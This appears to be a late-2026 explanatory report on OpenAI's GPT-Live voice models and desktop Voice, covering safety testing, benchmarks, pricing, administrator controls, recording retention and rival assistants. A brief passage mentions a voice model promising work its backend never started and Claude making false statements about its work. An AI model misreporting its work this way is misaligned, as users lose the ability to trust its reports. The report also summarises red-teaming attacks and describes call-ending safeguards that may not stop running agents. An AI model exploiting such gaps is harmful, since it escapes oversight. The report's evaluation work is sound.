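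Two production scores fell. GPT-Live-1 did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and GPT-Live-1 mini did slightly worse on sexual content. OpenAI says neither change is statistically significant, but it doesn't publish the number of prompts. With fewer than about 270 independent prompts per model, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would miss the usual threshold for significance, so the lack of significance doesn't rule out a modest decline.

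GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91 on emotional reliance in the synthetic set. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep trying to steer the model toward an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance tends to develop over time, so a short artificial prompt may be a poor test of it.

The choice of prompts also favours the new models, because OpenAI built the production set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally. Almost any different model would look better on a test chosen partly for its predecessor's failures. For the same reason, the scores don't show how often either model gives an unsafe answer in ordinary use.

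OpenAI also had internal and external testers attack the models in several languages, a practice called red teaming. They did one round before the models had any safety training, to get a baseline, and two more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. They worked without the outer protections that ChatGPT adds, so they were testing the models' own training. Their attacks included scams, impersonation, childlike voices and altered audio. Early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while the models already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust but didn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

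None of the tests published in the July card has the voice model send an email, change a file or operate a program. The tests also don't measure misheard instructions, commands from bystanders or prompt injection. The altered audio in the tests is the closest they come to an attack by sound, but OpenAI doesn't describe the alterations or report separate results for them.

The July scores are also for models that the Live option no longer uses, so they don't show how the current model performs. OpenAI has published a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1, which its *Deployment safety* page lists among its recent updates.

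### Interrupting a response or ending the call

ChatGPT also checks what the user and the voice model say as they talk. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. OpenAI has automated monitors for conversations about biological and chemical dangers. These monitors may end the call or make the service worse for people who repeatedly misuse it.

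A spoken response has to be checked while the model is speaking because the user hears the words as the model produces them. A text service can check a whole answer before showing it, but a full-duplex model would lose its natural timing if it waited that long.

Ending a call may not stop an agent. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card what happens to running tasks when a safeguard ends the call. In the developer version, backend work continues even if the application tells GPT-Live to drop a subject, so OpenAI tells developers to block the action separately. If the desktop app works the same way, a safeguard could end the call without stopping the agent from sending the email.

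### How far the backend's safeguards reach

OpenAI says delegated work is subject to the safety training and safeguards of the model that does it. If a user asks aloud for help breaking into a company's network, the backend model should refuse, just as it would if the request were typed.

OpenAI also used this division to assess severe risks. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that, without delegation, neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, or AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reasoned that the voice models lacked broad access to tools of their own and couldn't run code. It didn't test them for self-improvement, because they had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence.

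This argument is sound for the voice models alone, but the desktop app pairs the voice model with an agent that can run code. The backend has also become more capable since July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI treats all three versions of GPT-5.6, another of the later backend choices, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and has added safeguards to match. Protection against dangerous requests therefore depends almost entirely on whether those safeguards work as well when the request comes through a voice model.

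In July, OpenAI promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. Fifteen days later, it released desktop Voice, which can direct agents that run commands. The promise applied to this release only if the agents' tools count as the voice model's own. If GPT-Live only passes requests to Codex, the tools still belong to Codex, although the user can now do far more by speaking.

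The backend's safeguards are much less useful against the mistakes in the Keller example. Offering a client 50% off is legitimate, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse it. A backend that receives only text also can't detect that someone at the next desk said "Make it twenty." It can ask for confirmation before sending, but the user still has to spot the error.

Outside developers can't always rely on OpenAI's safeguards, because a backend from another company has whatever protections that company gave it. OpenAI also leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application, so a careless developer could build an assistant that sends emails without asking for approval.

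## What tests show about conversation and task success

OpenAI published results for GPT-Live-1 in July and September 2026. Most of the scores measure the voice model and a backend model together, so a high score can come from either one. Outside researchers have since run their own tests, including one where the user asks for five things at once.

### The July comparisons with Advanced Voice Mode

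OpenAI had people compare matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes with the new and old systems. Participants judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and which system they preferred overall. They preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and GPT-Live-1 mini to Advanced Voice Mode 69.2% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. These are the most informative of the July results about the voice model, but they measure people's impressions, not whether the system got details such as a flight time right.

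Early reactions outside OpenAI varied. Willison (2026), a developer who had used a preview on an iPhone for a few weeks, called the new model very impressive. A day after the release, the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 published a more critical article, *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* (roughly, "OpenAI's new voice model started by annoying its users"). The article argued that voice assistants must also learn to keep quiet.

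Two other July tests measure accuracy. GPQA consists of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-Live-1 at its High reasoning setting answered 84.2% correctly, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2%, the mini version 31.6% and Advanced Voice Mode 0.7%.

These gains come mostly from the backend. Advanced Voice Mode relied on a model from the GPT-4o era, as Willison noted, while GPT-Live-1 could pass the questions to GPT-5.5. Every comparison OpenAI published in July was with its own older voice system, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. A comparison with GPT-5.5 answering the same questions in text would be more useful because it would show how much is lost when one model passes a question to another.

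The last July test, τ³-Voice Telecom, is closer to real work. A simulated customer calls with a phone problem, and the assistant has to solve it over several turns. OpenAI used its own variant, with a customer simulated by its latest reasoning models, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public version. The approximate results were:

| System | Tasks solved | Duration |
|---|---|---|
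| Advanced Voice Mode | 30% | 385 seconds |
| GPT-Live-1, Instant | 37% | 225 seconds |
| GPT-Live-1, High | 65% | 385 seconds |

The two GPT-Live-1 rows use the same voice model, but Instant pairs it with GPT-5.5 Instant and High pairs it with GPT-5.5 Thinking at high effort, so the 28-point difference comes from the backend model. High is slower, but fewer of its conversations fail. If the durations are averages over all attempts, both settings take about ten minutes of conversation per solved problem, and Advanced Voice Mode takes about 21.

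### Customer service and banking by voice

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3, a benchmark of complete spoken tasks, when paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort. One part of the benchmark covers customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies. Another has 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to look up information and use account tools.

The customer-service part covers the same three domains as the original public benchmark, which Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) describe in *τ-Voice*. It has 278 tasks, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting the delivery address in the same call. A simulated customer speaks to the agent, which must follow the company's rules and update the company's database. Software then compares the database with the correct final state, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the customer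 the required information. The score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that the agent completes on a single attempt, regardless of how pleasantly it converses.

OpenAI's headline score gives the three domains equal weight. The original benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 114 in each of the other two domains. If OpenAI used the same task counts, each airline task affects the score more than twice as much as each retail task.

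Voice agents have improved quickly on these tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *τ-voice* that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% about eight months later. By late October 2026, Sierra's leaderboard listed GPT-Live-1 at 84.7% on English tasks, according to *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Delegation probably explains much of that last jump. In March, Ray and colleagues found that voice agents solved 31–51% of the tasks with clear audio, while GPT-5 solved 85% in text. Mishearing explains only part of this gap, because GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, solved 54%, barely more than the best voice agent. The voice agents mainly lacked the ability to think a problem through while keeping up a conversation, and a reasoning model in the background provides that ability.

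The agents' scores still fell to 26–38% when the audio included noise, varied accents and interruptions. Accents lowered scores the most, though their effect ranged from severe for xAI's agent to almost none for Google's.

GPT-Live-1's score of 84.7% is close to the best text score Sierra reports, about 85%. But that text score comes from older models such as GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra might score higher in text, so working through speech may still lower GPT-Live-1's score.

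### Pauses, interruptions and hesitant speech

OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, its turn-based model for developers, on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. Scores depend on how often and how quickly the system starts talking, which it should do after a finished question but not during a pause. OpenAI ran a related test with background voices and remarks addressed to another person. These tests come closest to measuring the voice model alone, but a system can pass them without completing any tasks.

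An independent comparison of the same two models gives a more mixed picture. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, played identical synthetic speech to seven voice systems. GPT-Live-1 passed 86% of the timing tests and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 70%:

| What the system had to do | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait through a 1.5-second pause in a sentence | 77% | 87% |
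| Start answering promptly after the user finished | 97% | 93% |
| Switch to a new request when interrupted | 93% | 90% |
| Continue its answer when the user said "mhm" | 97% | 50% |
| Show that it was listening during a long turn | 60% | 10% |

GPT-Live-1 did much better with small signs of listening, both its own and the user's, but it waited through fewer pauses. The researchers then found that a network delay of about 1.5 seconds had inflated its timing score. Measured by the server's own clock, GPT-Live-1 spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses, and in 21 of 30 other tests it began answering before the user had finished. The delay had shifted many of these early starts to after the user had finished. Without the delay, the timing score falls to 56%.

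This weakens the claim that a full-duplex model waits when it should. In the earlier calendar example, GPT-Live could easily have started talking before the user added "and Friday". On a faster connection, users might notice such interruptions more often. But the researchers' instructions mentioned correcting grammar on request, which may have made the model more likely to speak. During some pauses, it gave unrequested advice such as "You don't need a comma". The other hosted systems don't report server times, so the 56% can't be compared with GPT-Realtime-2.1's 70%.

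Speak, which makes a language tutor, reported better results. It told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think and cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. Both results can be right, because Speak could adjust its prompt to its learners, and turn-based systems work especially badly for people who pause to search for a foreign word.

In *InteractionBench*, better timing didn't bring better answers. On 50 small spoken tasks, such as solving logic puzzles and staying quiet while the user thinks aloud, GPT-Live-1 backed by GPT-5.5 passed 34. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 35, and a simple chain of separate speech and text models passed 38. These differences are too small to rank the systems. GPT-Live-1 did well at keeping facts straight over long conversations, answering 44 of 52 questions correctly.

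Hesitation can change the content of a request as well as its timing. If someone says "Book Tuesday, um, no, Wednesday", the system has to book Wednesday. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of real people and tasks that needed several linked tool calls. An earlier GPT-Realtime model passed 60% of the tests.

OpenAI included a test of this kind in September, with separate scores for the sequence of tool calls and for how well the spoken answer matches what the user wanted. It paired GPT-Live-1 with Terra at low reasoning effort for this test but with Astra for Tau3, so a user who picks one backend can't expect the best score on both.

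### Five requests at once

The nearest published test to directing several agents comes from Tencent. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, a simulated user asks for five things in one go, all related to a goal such as preparing for a journey. The tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds, so some results are ready while other work continues. In some versions, the user changes the request in the meantime. GPT-Live-1, with GPT-5.6 Terra as its backend, got these results in 20 cases of each kind:

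| What the user did | GPT-Live-1 reported every required result | GPT-Live-1 followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Made no change | 90% | Not applicable |
| Asked to hear one result first | 85% | 80% |
| Withdrew one request | 90% | 40% |
| Added a sixth request | 55% | 75% |

GPT-Live-1 started all the jobs in parallel and usually reported every result if the user didn't change the requests. Withdrawn requests were the hardest change to handle. If the user said that a family member had already answered one of the questions, GPT-Live-1 often read out the answer anyway. The older GPT-Realtime-1.5 followed 90% of withdrawals. When the user added a request, GPT-Live-1 was more likely to leave out at least one result.

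The paper's headline figures for GPT-Live-1 look much worse, at 15% for following changes and 30% for complete reports. A scenario appears to count as a success only if the agent handled all three kinds of change in it, so these figures shouldn't be read as the chance that a single correction works.

GPT-Live-1 was also slow to report results. It began reporting 3.9 seconds after a result was ready when there was only one task, and 33.7 seconds after when there were several. One reason, according to He and colleagues at Tencent, is that an agent may still be asking about one task when another finishes. GPT-Live-1 also left 7.5% of the user's questions about progress unanswered, the highest share among the five systems.

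GPT-Live-1 was much better than its rivals at resuming an interrupted report. When the user interrupted with a question, it answered and went back to the report in 90% of cases. It left out 7% of the items, while the other four systems left out between 40% and 80%. For someone listening to an agent's findings, this may matter more than the half-second differences in reply time that companies advertise.

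The speech was synthetic English without background noise, and the tools were mock functions that returned prepared results. This setup could not test what happens when a coding agent misunderstands its brief, gets stuck or needs approval halfway through.

### How small error rates add up

A spoken task succeeds if ChatGPT understands it and the agent then carries it out correctly, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of these two steps. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT understands 95% of tasks and the agent correctly carries out 90% of those, then 85.5% of tasks succeed (0.95 × 0.90). The chance that three tasks all succeed is then about 63% (0.855³), provided that an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more likely.

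| Invented success rates | One task | All of three tasks | All of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% understood, 90% carried out | 86% | 63% | 46% |
| Better understanding: 99% and 90% | 89% | 71% | 56% |
| Better agent: 95% and 97% | 92% | 78% | 66% |

In this example, each spoken request will probably succeed, but if a user makes five, at least one will probably fail. Improving the agent helps more here because it has more room to improve. In a noisy room, the reverse could be true.

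In real use, errors tend to cluster. Background noise can spoil several requests at once, and all of them may succeed when it's quiet. The user can also catch and correct a mistake, so a failed first attempt isn't always a failed task.

The Tencent test gives a rough estimate of the first factor under good conditions. GPT-Live-1 chose every tool and detail correctly on the first attempt in about 89% of the cases with several tasks. If errors were independent, that would imply about 98% accuracy on each task. The test provides little evidence about the second factor because the mock tools didn't have to do any real work.

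### Speaking compared with typing

Vaughan passes on the advice to type detailed requirements and then steer by voice, and the tests support typing the requirements. Ray and colleagues instructed their voice agents to have customers spell out names, email addresses and ID numbers letter by letter, a step that typing makes unnecessary. In the Tencent recordings, agents with several tasks asked users to spell things out more often.

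This may have improved since. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1.1 recognizes letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better, according to a Chinese news report on the model's November release to developers (凤凰网科技, *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026). OpenAI gave no scores with the claim. All the tests above used GPT-Live-1, which the app's Live option no longer runs.

Tests give less support to the idea that speech is good for steering. Saying "Leave that one out" while doing something else is convenient, but GPT-Live-1 handled only 40% of such withdrawals correctly in the Tencent test.

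*τ-Voice* comes closest of these tests to comparing speaking with typing, because text and voice agents attempt the same tasks. However, the customers are simulated and the agents differ, so it can't show whether a person gets more done by talking. A study would need to measure how long people take to complete the same desktop jobs correctly by speaking and by typing. OpenAI has published no such study of ChatGPT Voice.

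### Reports from customers and desktop users

OpenAI's customers report gains in their own products. Yelp's chief technology officer, Alex Levy, said GPT-Live-1 brought "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" when it answered calls about reservations and food orders. Handling a call may include completing the caller's task, but Levy gave no figure. Tony Stoyanov, whose company handles conversations with patients, said the model made the company's code base 80% simpler and removed 23,000 lines. That saves its programmers effort, but it doesn't show that more patients got the right appointment. OpenAI chose these quotations for its announcement, so they probably come from its more satisfied customers.

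The evidence on the desktop feature is even thinner. It consists mainly of the podcast demonstration by an OpenAI employee, the account of a bug fix by a user Noqta doesn't name, and the impressions of Every's staff. These show that the feature can work but not how often it does, since people are more likely to publish successful demonstrations. The MacStories review of computer use predates desktop Voice.

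None of these published tests covers controlling several agents by voice or operating a program on the screen. In the Tencent test, one voice agent calls several functions, so it doesn't have to find the right thread or redirect another agent that is already editing files.

Researchers have begun to define what such a test would need. For live voice systems with background agents, *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026) treats a result as correct only if it belongs to the right task, fits the conversation and arrives at the right time. In the earlier example with three coding tasks, a tester would have to check which agent received "Leave the old login page alone", whether the other two kept working undisturbed, and whether the finished code still let people sign in.

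## What it costs, who may use it and what is recorded

OpenAI charges for desktop Voice by the minute and for the agents' work by the token. If ten employees each talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every working day, they use 4,200 minutes in a month with 21 working days.

### A month's bill for ten employees

The clearest current price is for Enterprise customers who pay in dollars. In late October, OpenAI listed "Voice in Desktop" at $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of the backend model. It listed Voice in Chat separately at the same price. A company whose employees are connected for a total of 4,200 minutes a month would pay $210 for connection time.

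The rest of the bill depends on what they ask for. Suppose each employee asks ten questions a day that go to the backend model and starts five Codex tasks. If a question uses 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs 2.5 cents with GPT-6 Sol. A typical Codex task with GPT-6.2 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits, according to OpenAI's price list for customers who pay in credits. A credit is worth about 4 cents, since OpenAI values 2,500 credits at $100.

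| Charge | Monthly use | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connected voice time | 4,200 minutes | $210 |
| Backend model | 2,100 questions | $53 |
| Agents | 1,050 Codex tasks | $84–$630 |
| Total | | $347–$893 |

The agents' share of the cost could easily be higher. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs $100–$200 per developer per month on average, including typed work. For ten such developers, connected voice time would add roughly 10–20% to the bill. The agents' cost also depends on the model. The same 2,100 questions would cost about $263 with GPT-6 Astra. Fast mode doubles the price of the agents' tokens. Auto-review, which automatically checks an agent's actions, is free.

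Employees can also run up voice charges without saying much, because OpenAI bills for connected minutes, which presumably include silence. If all ten left a conversation open for an eight-hour day while their agents worked, connected time alone would cost $5,040 a month. ChatGPT can now check whether a background conversation is still active and end it if nobody answers, but OpenAI described this safeguard in August for mobile only.

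### The July price for Business workspaces

When desktop Voice came out in July, OpenAI charged Business workspaces about 6 credits a minute for it. At that rate, the ten employees would use 25,200 credits a month, worth $1,008, which is nearly five times the current Enterprise price. This again excludes the cost of any work agents do.

In July, Voice in Chat cost Business workspaces 5 credits a minute after one included hour. By late November, OpenAI had cut the rate to 1.25 credits a minute, or 5 cents, which matches the price in dollars. OpenAI also charges outside developers 5 cents a minute for GPT-Live-1.

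Whether Business customers now pay 1.25 credits on the desktop is less certain. The November price list has a single row for "Voice in ChatGPT", but the help page on Voice refers desktop users to separate pricing and limits. The desktop rate has probably fallen as well, since otherwise Business customers would pay 24 cents for something that costs Enterprise customers 5 cents. Still, a Business owner may want to check the desktop price before budgeting $210 instead of $1,008.

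Business customers also pay for seats. A Standard seat costs $25 a month and a Premium seat $125, or $20 and $100 with annual billing. Each seat includes some use of Work and Codex, which the agents use up before any purchased credits. A company whose employees start only a few small tasks may therefore pay nothing extra for the agents.

According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, a Business user who has used up the included usage loses access to the feature until the owner buys more credits. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces that pay in credits, eligible use can continue after the credits run out and appear on a later bill, because the default overage limit is "No limit". An owner can set the limit to zero, but requests already under way may still finish.

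### Which plans include it

Desktop Voice launched on the Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans, according to OpenAI's forum post *ChatGPT Voice is now in the desktop app*. OpenAI's guide to the feature still lists those five. Free and Go users can talk to ChatGPT in Chat, but the guide doesn't list them as able to direct agents by voice on a computer.

For Voice in Chat, OpenAI sets these limits on personal plans, measured over a rolling 24 hours:

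| Plan | Voice in Chat | Desktop Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Limited time with GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, the smaller model | Not listed |
| Go | 3 hours with GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | Not listed |
| Plus | 3 hours with GPT-Live-1.1 | Yes |
| Pro, $100 a month | 15 hours with GPT-Live-1.1 | Yes |
| Pro, $200 a month | Unlimited, except for safeguards against abuse | Yes |

These hours also cover Voice in Work on the web and on phones, but not in the desktop app. The desktop app has its own allowance, which OpenAI set at about 45 minutes in every five hours for Enterprise customers on older contracts.

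On 9 September, OpenAI changed the Chat limits. It moved Go users from GPT-Live-1 to the mini version, and Plus and Pro users no longer switch to the mini version when they reach their limit (OpenAI, 2026). Personal users can buy credits for more agent work, but OpenAI's examples of supported features don't include Voice.

The main change in availability since July is that Voice in Work has come to phones and the web. OpenAI's help page now also lists Healthcare workspaces as eligible for Voice, including on the desktop.

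On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will retire Advanced Voice Mode and Standard Voice Mode and move anyone who still uses them to Live. Phone users will then lose video and screen sharing, unless OpenAI adds those features to Live first.

### What an administrator can turn off

In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, an owner can remove Voice entirely by turning off a setting called "Advanced voice capabilities". Most of the other controls apply to the agents, whether an employee speaks or types:

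| What the employer wants to prevent | Setting | What employees can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks on OpenAI's computers | Turn off Work Cloud and leave Work Local on | Run Work on their own computers |
| Coding tasks on employees' computers | Turn off Codex Local | Use Chat, and Work if their role allows it |
| Changes to data in a connected app | Allow only "read" actions for that app | Have ChatGPT look things up in it |
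| Use of a Mac after its screen locks | Turn off remote computer use in the Codex policy settings | Have an agent operate programs while the Mac is unlocked |

Administrators can apply the Work settings to everyone or to particular roles, so a company could let its programmers run cloud tasks and restrict its finance staff to local ones. Turning off Work Local or Work Cloud doesn't affect Codex Local. OpenAI provides separate controls for browser use and network access.

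Unlike Computer History, which an administrator has to enable, the Apple Messages plugin is available on Macs unless an administrator blocks it through the Computer Use control. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve the text and recipients before it sends a message.

These settings don't include a switch for desktop Voice alone. An employer that wants people to talk to ChatGPT but not direct agents by voice could turn off Work and Codex, but then employees couldn't use the agents by typing either. OpenAI describes Screen context, which lets Voice capture the front window, as a setting that the user controls.

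### Recordings, transcripts and deletion

OpenAI stores audio clips from Live conversations with the transcript in the user's chat history. It keeps the clips for 30 days, but the transcript stays unless the user deletes the chat. Archiving a chat only hides it from the sidebar.

Deleting a chat also deletes its audio, but possibly no sooner than the clips' normal 30-day expiry, because OpenAI promises to delete them within 30 days of the request. OpenAI may keep a clip longer for security, safety or legal reasons, or if the user agreed to share it for training and OpenAI has already separated it from the user's account.

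Standard Voice Mode stores less. OpenAI deletes the audio once transcription finishes or fails, unless the user has chosen to share recordings. When OpenAI retires this mode, users will lose the only option that doesn't normally keep a recording.

On a personal plan, OpenAI may train its models on the transcripts of voice conversations if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It trains on the recordings only if the user also turns on "Include your audio recordings" or otherwise chooses to share a clip. OpenAI's staff may listen to shared clips, for example to find what ChatGPT misheard, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in a clip before training on it. Users can stop sharing at any time, but OpenAI may keep using clips it has already separated from their accounts.

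OpenAI promises not to train on data from Business workspaces by default, so employers have a good reason to provide these accounts instead of letting staff use their own. If an employee discusses a client through a personal Plus account with "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may train on the transcript, and the employer's settings can't prevent it.

### Appshots and local files

The 30-day rule covers audio and video clips, not Appshots. The help page on Voice gives no retention period for Appshots, but OpenAI describes them as attachments to a thread, so they probably last as long as the thread does. If a user shows ChatGPT a payroll spreadsheet in an Appshot, the picture may therefore remain after the recording disappears a month later.

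The training rules are similarly unclear about Appshots. On personal plans, OpenAI may use "transcripts and other files" from voice conversations for training if the user allows it. An Appshot could well count as one of those files, and it may contain far more private information than what the user said about it.

Even when an agent works on the user's own computer, OpenAI may store the messages and "task context" in the cloud. OpenAI doesn't define task context, but an agent summarizing a contract stored there has to send at least some of the contract's text to a model. OpenAI advises users to grant access only to the files a task needs.

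Deleting a voice conversation might not delete everything it started. OpenAI's description of deletion covers the chat and its clips, but tasks can run in separate threads, so removing a task completely may also require deleting its thread. Any documents the agent saved on the computer would presumably remain until the user deletes them.

### Colleagues in a shared office

A colleague at the next desk has none of these controls. GPT-Live receives whatever the user's microphone picks up while it is on, and the colleague's words may end up in the clip that OpenAI keeps for 30 days, even if GPT-Live ignores them. If the user has a personal account and shares recordings for training, OpenAI's staff could hear the colleague too. The colleague can't see or delete the chat and may not know it exists.

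Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. A conversation isn't confidential if the participants could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. Talk across an open-plan office may fall under that exception, but a conversation in a closed meeting room is less likely to. An accidental recording may also lack the required intent, although that is harder to argue if the user knowingly leaves Voice on during a meeting. Anyone whose confidential conversation is recorded illegally can sue for at least $5,000 per violation.

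The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more broadly because it doesn't require the conversation to be confidential. A recording is personal data if someone can identify the speaker, and the exemption for household activities doesn't cover an office. The company therefore needs a legal basis for the recording, and has to tell colleagues what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. Their consent may not be enough, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer's request. The company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its need for the recording against the colleagues' privacy.

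Under the GDPR, the colleague can also ask for a copy of the recording or for its deletion. The company might struggle to comply, because the clip is in another employee's chat history and the transcript may not identify the colleague.

The company can avoid much of this by having employees use Voice in a separate room, or with a headset whose microphone picks up little besides their own voice. It should also tell them to mute ChatGPT when someone comes over to talk. Muting doesn't stop the agents, but employees have to unmute to give them new instructions by voice.

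## How rival voice assistants carry out tasks

Anthropic updated the voice mode of its AI assistant, Claude, on the same day OpenAI released desktop Voice. The update let Claude make changes in connected services during a spoken conversation. In one example from Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), a user who is running late asks Claude to push a Google Calendar meeting back by 30 minutes.

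Three other companies have competing products. Google offers Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its Gemini assistant. xAI, whose own pages now call it SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI, offers Grok Voice and a team of agents called Grok Bot. Microsoft lets Windows users talk to its Copilot assistant. In late 2026, they compare like this:

| | Claude | Gemini | Grok | Copilot on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it listen while speaking? | It takes turns, but stops when interrupted | Unclear since the September update | Yes, according to press coverage | It seems to take turns, but the user can interrupt |
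| Does a second model do the work? | No, the selected Claude model talks and acts | Unclear | Yes, agents do the complex jobs | Unclear |
| Can it operate programs? | Probably, in the newest version of the app | The Mac app can rewrite text in other programs | Yes, on a computer in the cloud | Only through a feature that was experimental in 2025 |
| Can it direct several agents? | One task can have several parts running at once | No sign of it | Yes in writing, and possibly by voice | Not among the uses Microsoft lists |
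| How does the user approve an action? | Claude asks before using a tool or program | The user turns on screen reading in the settings; the rest is unclear | The agent asks when its rules require it | The user gives permission and can take over |

### One model or two

In Claude's voice mode, the user picks Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, and that model both holds the conversation and uses the tools. It listens, pauses to think, and then answers. Until July, voice ran only on Haiku, chosen for its speed, which Anthropic admits kept conversations "quick, but not always deep". OpenAI added a second model, whereas Anthropic uses the fastest version of whichever model the user selects and accepts the pause. Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, isn't offered in voice mode.

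When the same model takes a request and acts on it, nothing gets lost in between. A developer using GPT-Live has to guard against the voice model promising work that the backend never started. Claude can also make false statements about its work, but it doesn't have to pass the request to another model first. It may not hear the user any better than GPT-Live's backend does, though. According to Anthropic's *Use voice mode*, the user's words appear as text in the chat box on a computer, so Claude probably works from a transcript and misses the tone of voice.

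Claude is less suited to a list of errands. Anthropic warns that using several tools at once can add a short delay and advises users to ask the parts of a complex question one at a time. OpenAI's work-trip example, by contrast, combines three errands in one conversation.

Claude's push-to-talk mode guards against overheard speech by listening only while the user holds down a button. A colleague who says "Make it twenty" at any other moment can't change the draft. GPT-Live users can get much the same protection by muting the microphone, but they have to remember to do it.

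xAI's design is closer to OpenAI's. Noqta reported that the company had announced full-duplex voice about a week before desktop Voice came out. In Tesla cars, Grok Voice 3.0 handles simple requests through direct connections to services, such as checking the driver's schedule or replying to an email. For harder ones, such as ordering coffee or booking dinner, it uses Grok Bot, according to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, a report from the Chinese news site DoNews.

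Google introduced two new voice models on 15 September. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) describes them as the company's most advanced models for live dialogue. The name "Extended Thinking" suggests that Google, too, trades some speed for better answers. The second model powers Gemini Live as well as features in Gmail and the note-taking app Keep, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026). Rao wrote in July that Gemini Live couldn't speak, listen and coordinate tasks at the same time, but that was two months before the new models.

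SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) reports the best direct comparison of these voice models, which was run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In blind test calls, Grok completed 94.8% of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking 89.1%, and GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra 87.4%. People's preferences were closer, with Elo ratings of 1070 for Grok, 1048 for GPT-Live-1 and 990 for Gemini. On the usual Elo scale, these ratings mean that people would prefer Grok to GPT-Live-1 in about 53% of comparisons, and to Gemini in about 61%.

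xAI's table doesn't include Claude or Copilot, and the calls don't test whether an assistant can direct agents on a computer. The results also soon became outdated, because OpenAI began replacing GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT a day after xAI published them.

xAI charges developers 8 cents a minute for Grok Voice, compared with 5 cents for GPT-Live-1. But OpenAI's price leaves out the backend model, and Artificial Analysis found Grok cheaper for the same set of audio tasks, according to 杨.

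### Direct connections and screen control

To move the meeting, Claude can use a connector, Anthropic's name for a direct link to a service, much like a ChatGPT plugin. The connector limits what Claude can do. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude could only read and search through its Microsoft 365 connector until 7 July. It can now also send email and change calendar events if an administrator allows it. Its access to Microsoft Teams is still read-only, so if Claude mishears a request, it can't post the wrong message there through this connector.

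A connector doesn't make the permitted actions safer. It would send Maria Keller the mistaken 50% offer as reliably as the correct one.

Suppose the user also has to enter the new meeting time in an old booking program that has no connector. Claude would need computer use, which Anthropic released as a preview in March for Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes the order in which Claude tries its options:

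1. It uses a connector if there is one.
2. If there isn't, it may work in a browser.
3. If neither will do, it clicks and types in the program on the screen.

Anthropic says that getting messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and leads to more errors. OpenAI gives its users similar advice about when to use the screen.

Screen control can also have effects outside the program the user approved. For example, Anthropic says that if Claude clicks a link in an email program, Chrome may open even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Claude also takes screenshots as it works, so it can see any private information on the screen. Anthropic blocks some sensitive programs by default, such as those for trading shares, and doesn't offer computer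 use on its Team and Enterprise plans.

Giving the agent a different computer also limits the damage it can do. xAI's Bots share one in the cloud, where they can sign in to websites that don't connect to them directly, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). They can keep working after the user shuts their laptop, and a wrong click can't delete a file that exists only on the laptop. But they presumably can't use the old booking program if it runs only on the laptop.

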